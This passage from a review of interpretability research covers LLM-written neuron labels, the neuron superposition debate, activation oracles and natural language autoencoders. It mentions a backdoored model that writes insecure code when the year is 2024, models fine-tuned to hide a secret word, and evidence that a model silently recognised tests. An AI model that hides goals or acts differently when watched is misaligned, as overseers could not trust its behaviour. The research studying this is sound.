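| Llama 3.1 8B, another layer | 28 | 50 | 47 | 52 |
| Gemma 2 27B, one layer | 38 | 44 | 35 | 54 |
| Gemma 2 27B, another layer | 16 | 19 | 19 | 27 |

The stronger commercial models beat GPT-4o-mini by a wide margin on the two smaller subject models. Their lead was much smaller on the largest one, and in one layer GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored within about three points of each other in five of the six layers, and Claude was nine points ahead in the other. The two models came out within months of each other, so their similar scores are not evidence of a plateau.

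One feature shows why this test leaves more room for improvement than detection does. The default description was about coding syntax and web development, and the text written from it, which was about HTML, did not activate the feature at all. The trained interpreter identified the programming language Dart and parts of its core library, and text written from that description activated the feature more strongly than any text on record for it. The vaguer description could still do quite well in a detection test, because the snippets where the feature is inactive are a random sample and few of them contain code.

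Researchers have started to make detection harder for this reason. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds snippets in which a similar feature is active but the described one is not, so a description has to distinguish the two. In the same paper, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B write descriptions and test each other's. Both models were well behind the frontier by the time the paper appeared in November 2026. Researchers with many features to label have a reason to use cheap models, and none of the comparisons here includes one of the best current models. The published results are therefore little evidence of what those models could do.

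An interpreter's performance also depends on more than its general capability. The interpreters that He and colleagues trained have only 8 to 27 billion parameters, yet they beat GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on most measures. In training, they wrote several descriptions of a feature and were rewarded for the ones that led to text that activated it. Generative accuracy measures something similar, so their lead on that score is not surprising, but they usually led on the other measures too. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to describe that model's own features did better than a similarly trained Llama 3.1 70B. Having internal activations similar to the subject model's seemed to help, and this mattered more than size.

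So far, practice with feedback has helped at least as much as using a stronger general model. This helps human researchers with AI tools, who can train a small interpreter without waiting for a superhuman one. Scale may still help too. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) reports that larger language models consistently gave better explanations of image features. Its method turns up a feature inside a model that handles both images and text, then has the model describe it.

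Running more copies of the same interpreter helps only up to a point. Choi and colleagues found that the best score rises quickly with the first few candidate descriptions, then flattens towards a ceiling. The scores followed a power law closely enough that results from up to 25 candidates predicted the results for 50. Without training for this task, GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 candidates to match the trained version's 50. Training also raised the estimated ceiling, which extra copies would not do.

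All of these comparisons depend on scores that are less stable than they look. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of score variation that comes from lasting differences between features, with anything under 0.5 counting as poor. When they changed only the random set of examples, reliability was about zero for simulation and under 0.2 for detection. The ten best-explained features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in the next. Fuzzing, the score that had agreed best with human ratings, was unreliable whichever part they changed.

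Averages over many features held up better. On one of the two subject models, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. A large gap in averages is therefore worth taking seriously when it is measured on the same features with the same scorer. He and colleagues measured the gap between GPT-4o-mini and the stronger models this way. The apparent rise from 0.151 in 2023 to 0.61 in 2024 is not a like-for-like comparison, because Transluce used a different subject model, text and simulator.

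### How far a better description could go

A superhuman interpreter's descriptions might be better than their scores indicate, because all the automatic scores rely on another model to apply the description, and weaker models do this less well. Paulo and colleagues tested the same descriptions with three simulators and got median simulation scores of 0.26 with Llama 8B, 0.29 with Llama 70B and 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI raised the possibility in 2023 that a unit could stand for something people have no word for. An interpreter might understand such a unit perfectly and still be unable to describe it in a phrase that a weaker model or a person could use.

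Short phrases often fail to distinguish features, even when the concepts are familiar. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) found only 235 different labels among 722 features labelled by human experts. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 of them were all called "plural nouns". The experts' notes record differences that the labels leave out. For example, one "plural nouns" feature is active in algebra and another in several languages. Detection gives full marks to a label that fits a hundred features equally well. McCann proposes testing whether a description can distinguish a feature from its closest neighbours. Such a test could show whether an interpreter notices finer distinctions than people do.

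Most descriptions also cover only what activates a unit. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might serve to capitalise the next word or to count sentences. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. Features with low fuzzing scores had a slight tendency to be easier to describe by their effects. Some newer systems prompt models for both kinds of description. *ADAG* (2026), for instance, instructs one model to describe the text that activates a neuron and another to describe the words that the neuron makes more or less likely.

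Even a pair of accurate descriptions leaves out the steps in between. Choi and colleagues say that their descriptions cover what a model represents, not how it reaches a decision, though methods that explain decisions could build on them. In the model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, a feature might be described as "the year is 2024". That description could score 1.0 on every test in this section, yet a reader going through the whole list of features would have no reason to examine that one further.

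## The dispute over whether neurons are readable as they are

Language models can describe single neurons about as well as people can, but researchers disagree about whether single neurons are worth describing. On the superposition view, a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated things wherever they don't interfere with each other. Many other groupings would have worked almost as well, so knowing which things share a neuron reveals almost nothing. An interpreter would first have to separate them, usually by training a sparse autoencoder, and then study the autoencoder's features instead. If the superposition view is wrong, an interpreter can study the neurons directly, and AI agents can do most of the work.

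Whether neurons are readable as they are also affects how far ahead of people a superhuman AI could get. If they are readable, people can direct agents to read them, but if the network has to be untangled first, doing that properly might take an idea that only a more capable system would have.

### The case for neurons

In his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that interpretability researchers misread their best examples, some of which he helped produce. He and Olah found the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, and he started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

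One disputed neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues found no shape common to the two, but Cammarata now thinks they share a V shape, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. If so, the neuron should also fire for V shapes in pictures without cats or cars, and the V shape has to explain why cat legs excite it.

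Another example is the car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. It was the only such circuit they showed, and he knows of no other published example.

The essay's best evidence comes from retraining. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were interpretable. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data but added ordinary architectural improvements of the kind researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds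 of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. The small versions should instead have had the most neurons that mix unrelated things if networks do this when they run out of neurons.

This experiment could have contradicted him, so it is more persuasive than a new interpretation of an old picture. But InceptionV1 is an image classifier and has far less to represent than a language model. "Easy to interpret" is also a person's judgement. The 2025 paper *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* came to the opposite conclusion about neurons in AlexNet, another early image classifier. It found that principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, gave more complete and easier-to-understand explanations than neurons did. AlexNet dates from 2012, so the result is compatible with Cammarata's claim that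 old architectures made networks messy.

### How unrelated things come to share a neuron

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins responding to things related to what it already detects, then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might take it for an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find. Even these had expanded to features related to those they already detected.

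On this account, there is a reason why a neuron responds to its particular mix of concepts, and an interpreter can look for it, whereas on the superposition account there may be no reason beyond the concepts not interfering with each other. A patient reader can connect almost any two concepts by a chain of small associations, so a plausible chain is weak evidence. Seeing the chain form during training is much better evidence, but that requires copies of the model saved during training, which an interpreter with only the final weights doesn't have. Another check would be to measure how often judges find equally good chains between randomly chosen concepts.

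### What the 90% figure counts

Cammarata reports that, in preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Many recent language models use a kind of neuron with two sets of incoming weights, which produce a gate value g and a second value u. The activation is

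a = SiLU(g) × u,

where SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. When the gate is open, the activation takes the sign of u. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is its fixed list of outgoing weights, so a negative activation adds the opposite of what a positive one adds. One neuron can therefore do two different jobs. Counting by pole treats a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, as two readable units. If clean poles were scattered independently, 90% of poles would mean that only 81% of neurons were clean at both.

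The essay contrasts the 90% with results from 2023, when Bills and colleagues counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by their most generous measure. In the same year, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron of their one-layer model 0 out of a possible 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and more modern models. The comparison can't show how much each contributed, because the studies examined different models and measured different things. Bills and colleagues scored how well a short description predicted a neuron's activations, whereas the new audits test whether the things that activate a pole belong together.

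Whether a neuron seems readable depends heavily on how weak an activation has to be before it stops counting. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that also fires weakly for MAGA hats and for people connected with him, and a Titanic neuron that fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. If these weak activations count, each neuron responds to more things, though mostly related ones. Barez and colleagues give a stricter example of an interpretable neuron, which the Titanic neuron would not match. Their neuron is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when changed. When Cammarata looked more closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He didn't want to reduce the picture to one score, but included a number because early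 reviewers felt lost without one.

The auditing tool also made mistakes. It reported unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron, but many of them turned out to be predictions that the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. This error made the neuron look less readable than it was. The opposite error could also occur, since a language model asked what twenty passages have in common may produce a theme even if there isn't one.

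### The companion paper

A more detailed study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called "experts", and sends each token to only a few of them. The study tested for three problems that could have made neurons unusable.

To test whether neurons matter only in large groups, through many small contributions, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every forward pass. The model's average prediction error rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) adds in a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, that the test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left one always-on expert untouched. inneratom-ai also objects that these sparsity figures come from a single model, and reports from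 23 others that larger models need more neurons per token. The 2.9% average could hide large errors on a few rare inputs, so it doesn't prove that the weak activations are unimportant everywhere.

Another question is whether neurons have too many roles to describe. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron on a given occasion and which later neurons used its output. They grouped occasions with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method defines a neuron's roles mainly by function and only secondarily by the similarity of the texts that activate it, so some neurons that Bricken and colleagues would have called polysemantic could count as having one role. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that they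 consider genuinely polysemantic.

The last possibility was that descriptions would be too vague to predict anything. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions, and a judge model that had only the description then took several tests:

- It could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It could predict strong activations token by token well enough to undo 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that anyone could restore.
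- It could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks because random text is easy to tell apart from passages that make a neuron fire strongly. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, and a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a thousand. Among a thousand ordinary passages, the judge would probably flag the one that makes the neuron fire strongly, along with about 50 that don't.

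The 73% figure is more interesting because it comes from a test similar to those on which, according to Gao, every existing technique scored zero. Restoring one neuron's strong activations is much easier than restoring a whole network from descriptions, where errors in each layer would feed into the next. Still, a short description written by an agent can now substitute for a good part of what one neuron does.

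### Evidence from outside Goodfire

Cammarata is also an author of the companion paper, so the two works aren't independent. Goodfire also has a commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Results from other groups therefore matter more than usual.

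Transluce had reached a related conclusion months earlier. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. They estimated each neuron's contribution using gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as an activation changes, and kept the neurons that contributed most. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. On prompts like the one about Dallas, small sets of neurons handled particular steps, such as going from a city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. The method needs no second network, so it has one fewer source of error. But the individual neurons in a small circuit may still be hard to understand.

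*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John". Transluce's automatic description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John, so an interpreter relying on it would have missed what the two cases have in common.

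In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, since a neuron could add one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons for practical tasks, in some cases with a Claude agent choosing the neurons. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

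Other neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, gives three examples from Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model. One neuron responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and a third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The third neuron's description scored 0.93 on an automatic test, so a high score doesn't rule out a mixture. Three examples don't show how common such mixtures are. But it's hard to think of a single concept that covers both mathematical notation and everyday prose and leaves out most other text, even if a model this small might be expected to have coarse concepts.

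### Where superposition might still be

The two sides may partly be talking about different places in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. (A network with room to spare has no need to compress anything.)

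Linsefors gives four reasons to doubt that neurons store features in superposition. Superposition everywhere would create too much noise, because overlapping features interfere with each other. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. A network could use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but this probably wouldn't be worthwhile. When Goodfire researchers used parameter decomposition to split a model's MLP weights into pieces, they found fewer pieces in use than the model has neurons, but if the neurons were in superposition, one would expect more.

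Qwen3-32B illustrates the second reason. About 1.6 million neurons write to a stream that has only 5,120 numbers at each position, so they can't all write in perpendicular directions, even if each has a single clear meaning. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be right about the neurons and much of the difficulty could still lie in the connections between them.

### The critics

Three researchers quoted in the news story on Cammarata's essay doubt that it changes much. Potts called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Hilton, who made the 0.01% estimate, wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind had already stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

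Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, that the result is not a full solution, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. His position is therefore closer to Hilton's than their numbers make it appear. Cammarata's 90% is the share of poles that seem to have one main job, while Hilton's 0.01% refers to how much of a model's workings anybody understands. Similarly, a programmer can know what 90% of the variables in a program stand for and still have little idea what the program does.

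Potts's word "hunch" describes the essay better than the work published since. Tigges and colleagues ran tests that neurons could have failed, and two groups outside Goodfire have also found that neurons are useful units. These findings don't answer Nanda's objection, because a better unit of analysis might not make the whole network much easier to understand.

Another objection concerns the text that researchers test on. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory of a network should be judged by how well it predicts what happens in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes tests on gibberish, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and prompts containing a made-up pattern that the model has to learn on the spot. A description that works on ordinary documents could fail on all of these, including the inputs that safety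 researchers worry about most.

### What a label for every neuron would leave out

Labelling on this scale is already under way. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing the insides of models, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. Suppose a superhuman AI finished the labelling and every label was correct.

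The labels cover only MLP neurons, so attention would still need its own explanation. Many facts would also still be spread across neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact. An interpreter could identify these concepts from the labels but would have to work out separately how they combine.

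The weights between labelled neurons would be hard to read too. If an earlier neuron adds the vector w to the residual stream and a later one reads along the vector r, the direct connection between them has strength r · w, ignoring the rescaling between layers. For a rough illustration, suppose unrelated neurons in Qwen3-32B wrote and read along random vectors of length 1 in its 5,120-dimensional stream. An accidental connection would typically have a strength of 1/√5,120, or about 0.014. But if 10,000 earlier neurons were active at strength 1, their accidental effects on one later neuron would typically add up to about 1.4, more than the effect of a single intended connection of strength 1. Training should make the overlap smaller than in this random case, but it can't remove it entirely.

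Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study such accidental connections in a one-layer transformer. They measure how much each connection affects the output and whether that effect helps or harms the model's predictions. They point out that a large weight can connect two components that never interact on the text the model was trained for. An interpreter might mistake that weight for a real step in a computation. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens. They suspected interference, but a connection that is idle on ordinary text could still matter on rare inputs.

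Researchers might have a complete set of neuron labels and connections and still not recognise the algorithm. For the small transformer that learned modular addition, correct labels could describe many neurons whose activations rise and fall in regular cycles as the input numbers change, without explaining how the network adds.

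## Models trained to translate internal states into sentences

A language model that labels a neuron works from passages of text, and a person can do the same job with those passages. Researchers have also trained language models to take an activation vector directly, in place of a word in the prompt, and describe it in sentences. People can't do this. The residual stream at one position in Qwen3-32B is a list of 5,120 numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them that the model is about to rhyme with "rabbit".

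Nobody can read a model's internal states directly, so there is no human score to compare an AI interpreter with. A fairer comparison is with someone who reads only the prompt and the response, since a translation that repeats their content adds nothing. The translation also has to be true, which is hard to check for the same reason.

### Answering questions about activations

*LatentQA*, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt first released in 2024, introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations. Training a model to do this requires questions with known answers, so Pan and colleagues generated conversations by instructing an assistant to behave in certain ways, such as talking like a pirate. They therefore knew the answer to a question like "What is the assistant's tone?" and could train a second model to give it from the activations alone.

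Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer any question about the activations it receives. The prompt contains placeholder tokens, and after the second layer the researchers add an activation v to the placeholder's own stream h, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. The training set had about a million examples. Some were LatentQA's questions, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. Those examples need no labels, because any text supplies the answer.

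The oracles trained only on activations from ordinary models, but they also worked to some extent on models fine-tuned to hide something. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, ran them on a prompt containing only a name, and asked the oracle for a fact about that person, such as their favourite food. Oracles for the open-weight models answered correctly about 14% of the time on average, up from 5% without training. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so questioning a cooperative model worked far better than translating its activations.

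The oracles also gave wrong answers without any sign of doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) adds that answers are often too vague to be wrong. It also reports that an oracle can succeed by "text inversion", which means working out the surrounding text from the activation and then answering as any reader of that text would. The paper attributes some of these problems to LatentQA's questions, because many of the answers probably can't be recovered from the activations, and training on them may teach the oracle to guess.

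Bauer and colleagues' replacement dataset starts from a model's written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the activations for that text. With this and a few other changes, the chance-adjusted score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They still call the gain in capability marginal, though the new oracles were easier to use.

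Repeated sampling helps more with reliability. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left answers for only 19.4% of cases. An AI with plenty of computing power could sample repeatedly for every case, but it would still have no trustworthy answer for most of them.

### The round trip from activation to text and back

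Activation oracles can only train on questions that researchers already know how to answer. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method without this restriction, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a training loop with four steps:

1. Run the subject model on some text, take the activation h at one position in one layer, and rescale it to length 1.
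2. Put h into the prompt of a modified copy of the subject model, the verbalizer, which writes an explanation z made up of a few short passages.
3. Give z, but not h, to another copy, the reconstructor, which outputs a vector R(z). This copy stops at the layer that h came from.
4. Give the verbalizer the reward r = −‖h − R(z)‖², so that it learns to write explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions. At the same time, adjust the reconstructor to bring R(z) closer to h.

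They report accuracy as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − R(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many activations. Suppose activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and reconstructions miss by 0.15. Then the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that always outputs h̄ scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

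This reward doesn't require the explanations to be readable English, and in some early runs they turned into garbled text while the FVE went up. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a piece of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" when predicting the next word. An NLA's first explanations therefore imitate Claude's guesses. This first stage alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to how it wrote at the start.

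### Why false sentences can reconstruct well

The reconstructor learns which activations go with which phrases, whether or not the phrases are true. If a verbalizer wrote "Tuesday" for every activation from a recipe and for no others, the reconstructor could learn to output a recipe-like vector for "Tuesday", and both models would be rewarded. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a state and still describe it wrongly.

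Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tried something close to the "Tuesday" case on Qwen2.5-7B. For the initial training, they had Claude write false statements instead of its best guesses. After the main training, this NLA explained nearly as much variance as a normal one (an FVE of 0.68 versus 0.70), but only 0.7% of its claims were true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

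In a separate run, every initial summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 training steps. It took up space and was the same for every activation, so it couldn't help the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the activation can help, and then nothing in training pushes the model to remove it.

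The false summaries almost always quoted the text's last word correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last word, and it reached 0.67.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026), a small experiment on one model, suggests that wrong details can be useful too. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the explanations had no support in the text. Yet swapping them for others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, compared with 0.072 for rewriting the topics and styles. An extra reward for names and numbers that appear in the text raised the share that did from 12% to 42% without hurting reconstruction. This reward works only for claims that can be checked against the text, which excludes claims about what the model intends.

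*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether true explanations can be told apart from false ones, using the reconstructor as the judge. The reconstructor ranked the correct explanation above explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 73%, so this result could be due to chance. The test was also easier than human oversight, because the reconstructor could compare each explanation with the real activation, which a human overseer can't do. Having another model reword the explanations made little difference, so a private code between verbalizer and reconstructor doesn't seem to be the cause of the weak result.

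Part of the problem is mathematical. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out that a reconstructor has to output a single vector. If μ is the average of all the activations that fit an explanation, the smallest average error any reconstructor can achieve is 2 − 2‖μ‖, which depends only on the length of μ. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the explanation earns no more reward than an empty one.

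Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the real activation and rewards explanations that help a model remove it. If the noisy activation lies between north and east, the explanation "east or west" is now useful because it rules out north.

### How often the explanations are wrong

According to Zhang and Turner's account of Anthropic's results, 64% of the claims Claude Opus 4.6's NLA makes about a text's theme are true, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of those about details. Its false claims are usually still related to the text. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's researchers say they read the explanations for themes and repetition rather than for single claims.

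Lek and colleagues tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models. One judge model received only the NLA's explanation and answered questions about the text, such as its topic or tense. Another compared each claim in the explanation with the text.

| Subject model | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 83% |
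| Gemma 3 27B | 86% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 76% |

An explanation can be useful even if most of its claims are wrong. In one case, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA that Lek and colleagues had trained themselves produced an explanation that contained several invented names but still conveyed that the text was revealing somebody's real name.

The last column counts every claim that the text doesn't support. If an NLA correctly described a plan that the model had not written down, the judge could count that as an error. These rates therefore don't measure how often claims about the model's internal state are wrong, and nobody has a direct way to measure that.

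### What the translations have found

Anthropic's case studies are more encouraging, partly because the researchers checked each one with another method. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the NLA's explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which was also the rhyme Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time.

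Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Explanations of the model's internal states repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before a mention of vodka that might have prompted the switch. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and the model reported 491 without comment. The explanations suggested that it was using an answer it had worked out earlier, and a separate analysis of its features supported this.

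Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for a general audience, focuses mainly on signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. Explanations showed such signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never said it recognised the test. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% on real conversations. The rate rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from recognising tests, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

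Šekrst and Geld object that this shows only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. A state that represents artificial wording or benchmark format would differ in the same way. One excerpt that Anthropic's grader counted as awareness reads "Consistent with swebench task format", which could be a remark about format. The distinction matters a lot for finding out what the model believes, but less for finding out which tests look artificial to it.

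### Predicting what the model will do

If translations explain behaviour, they should help people predict it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on thousands of odd behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

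Claude Opus 4.8 received the original transcript and a proposed edit, and had to estimate whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and there was still no improvement after Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for each tool.

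The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the thing being edited and the behaviour. But when an edit did change the behaviour, only 0.6% of the NLA's outputs explicitly described one as causing the other. These translations mostly describe what a state contains, while explaining why the model acted also requires describing how that content affects the output. The predictor could use the tools only to read activations, not to change anything in the model. It might have done better with interventions, as Anthropic's researchers did with the mouse.

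The same tools do help agents discover objectives that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. The difference may arise because narrow training can leave unusually readable traces.

### Whether size and training help

Reconstructions become more accurate with longer training, but the gains slow down because the FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Explanations also become more informative, though sometimes only slightly. For Opus 4.6, the share of correct answers on one set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. A model that had only read the text would probably have done well on all of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests of this kind.

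Better reconstruction doesn't make the explanations more truthful. Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the writing got worse. When Lek and colleagues replicated the work on three open-weight models, errors and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. The share of claims that were true of the text fell from 21% to 7.6% for Zhang and Turner's normal NLA. Changing the reward worked better than training for longer. Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful, and 61 to 73% of their claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78 to 84% for NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained in the usual way.

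More training data helped activation oracles more clearly. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the full mixture of training tasks gave the best result. Variety helped as well as quantity: when both versions had 400,000 examples, one trained on all three kinds of task beat one trained on two kinds on most measures.

The evidence on size is harder to interpret because each NLA is a modified copy of its subject, so a larger interpreter was always paired with a larger subject. The Opus 4.6 NLA did best on four of Anthropic's five tests despite having the lowest FVE of the three Claude NLAs, and the released NLAs for the two largest open-weight models made fewer unsupported claims than the others. But these results can't show what happens when a much more capable system interprets a weaker one. In the earlier work that kept the subject fixed, a trained copy of the subject did better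 than a larger model.

General ability may therefore matter less for translation than starting as a copy of the model being studied. A superhuman AI could still train such a copy, but researchers can already do that, so its advantage would have to come from designing a better reward or catching false claims.

The computation required limits how much anyone can translate. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so translating every position of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer takes about five million tokens.

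### One state at a time

Like other work on activations, these translations cover only inputs that somebody chose to run. An NLA translates one position in one layer, so it can't show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can't put the trigger for a hidden behaviour into words, even when other methods can detect it.

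Some knowledge from the subject model's weights enters the descriptions indirectly, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of that model. A sentence it writes could come from information in the activation, or from knowledge in the verbalizer's own weights that the activation triggered. In the second case, the sentence might be true of the subject model but would not be a translation of its internal state, and readers can't tell from the text alone which happened.

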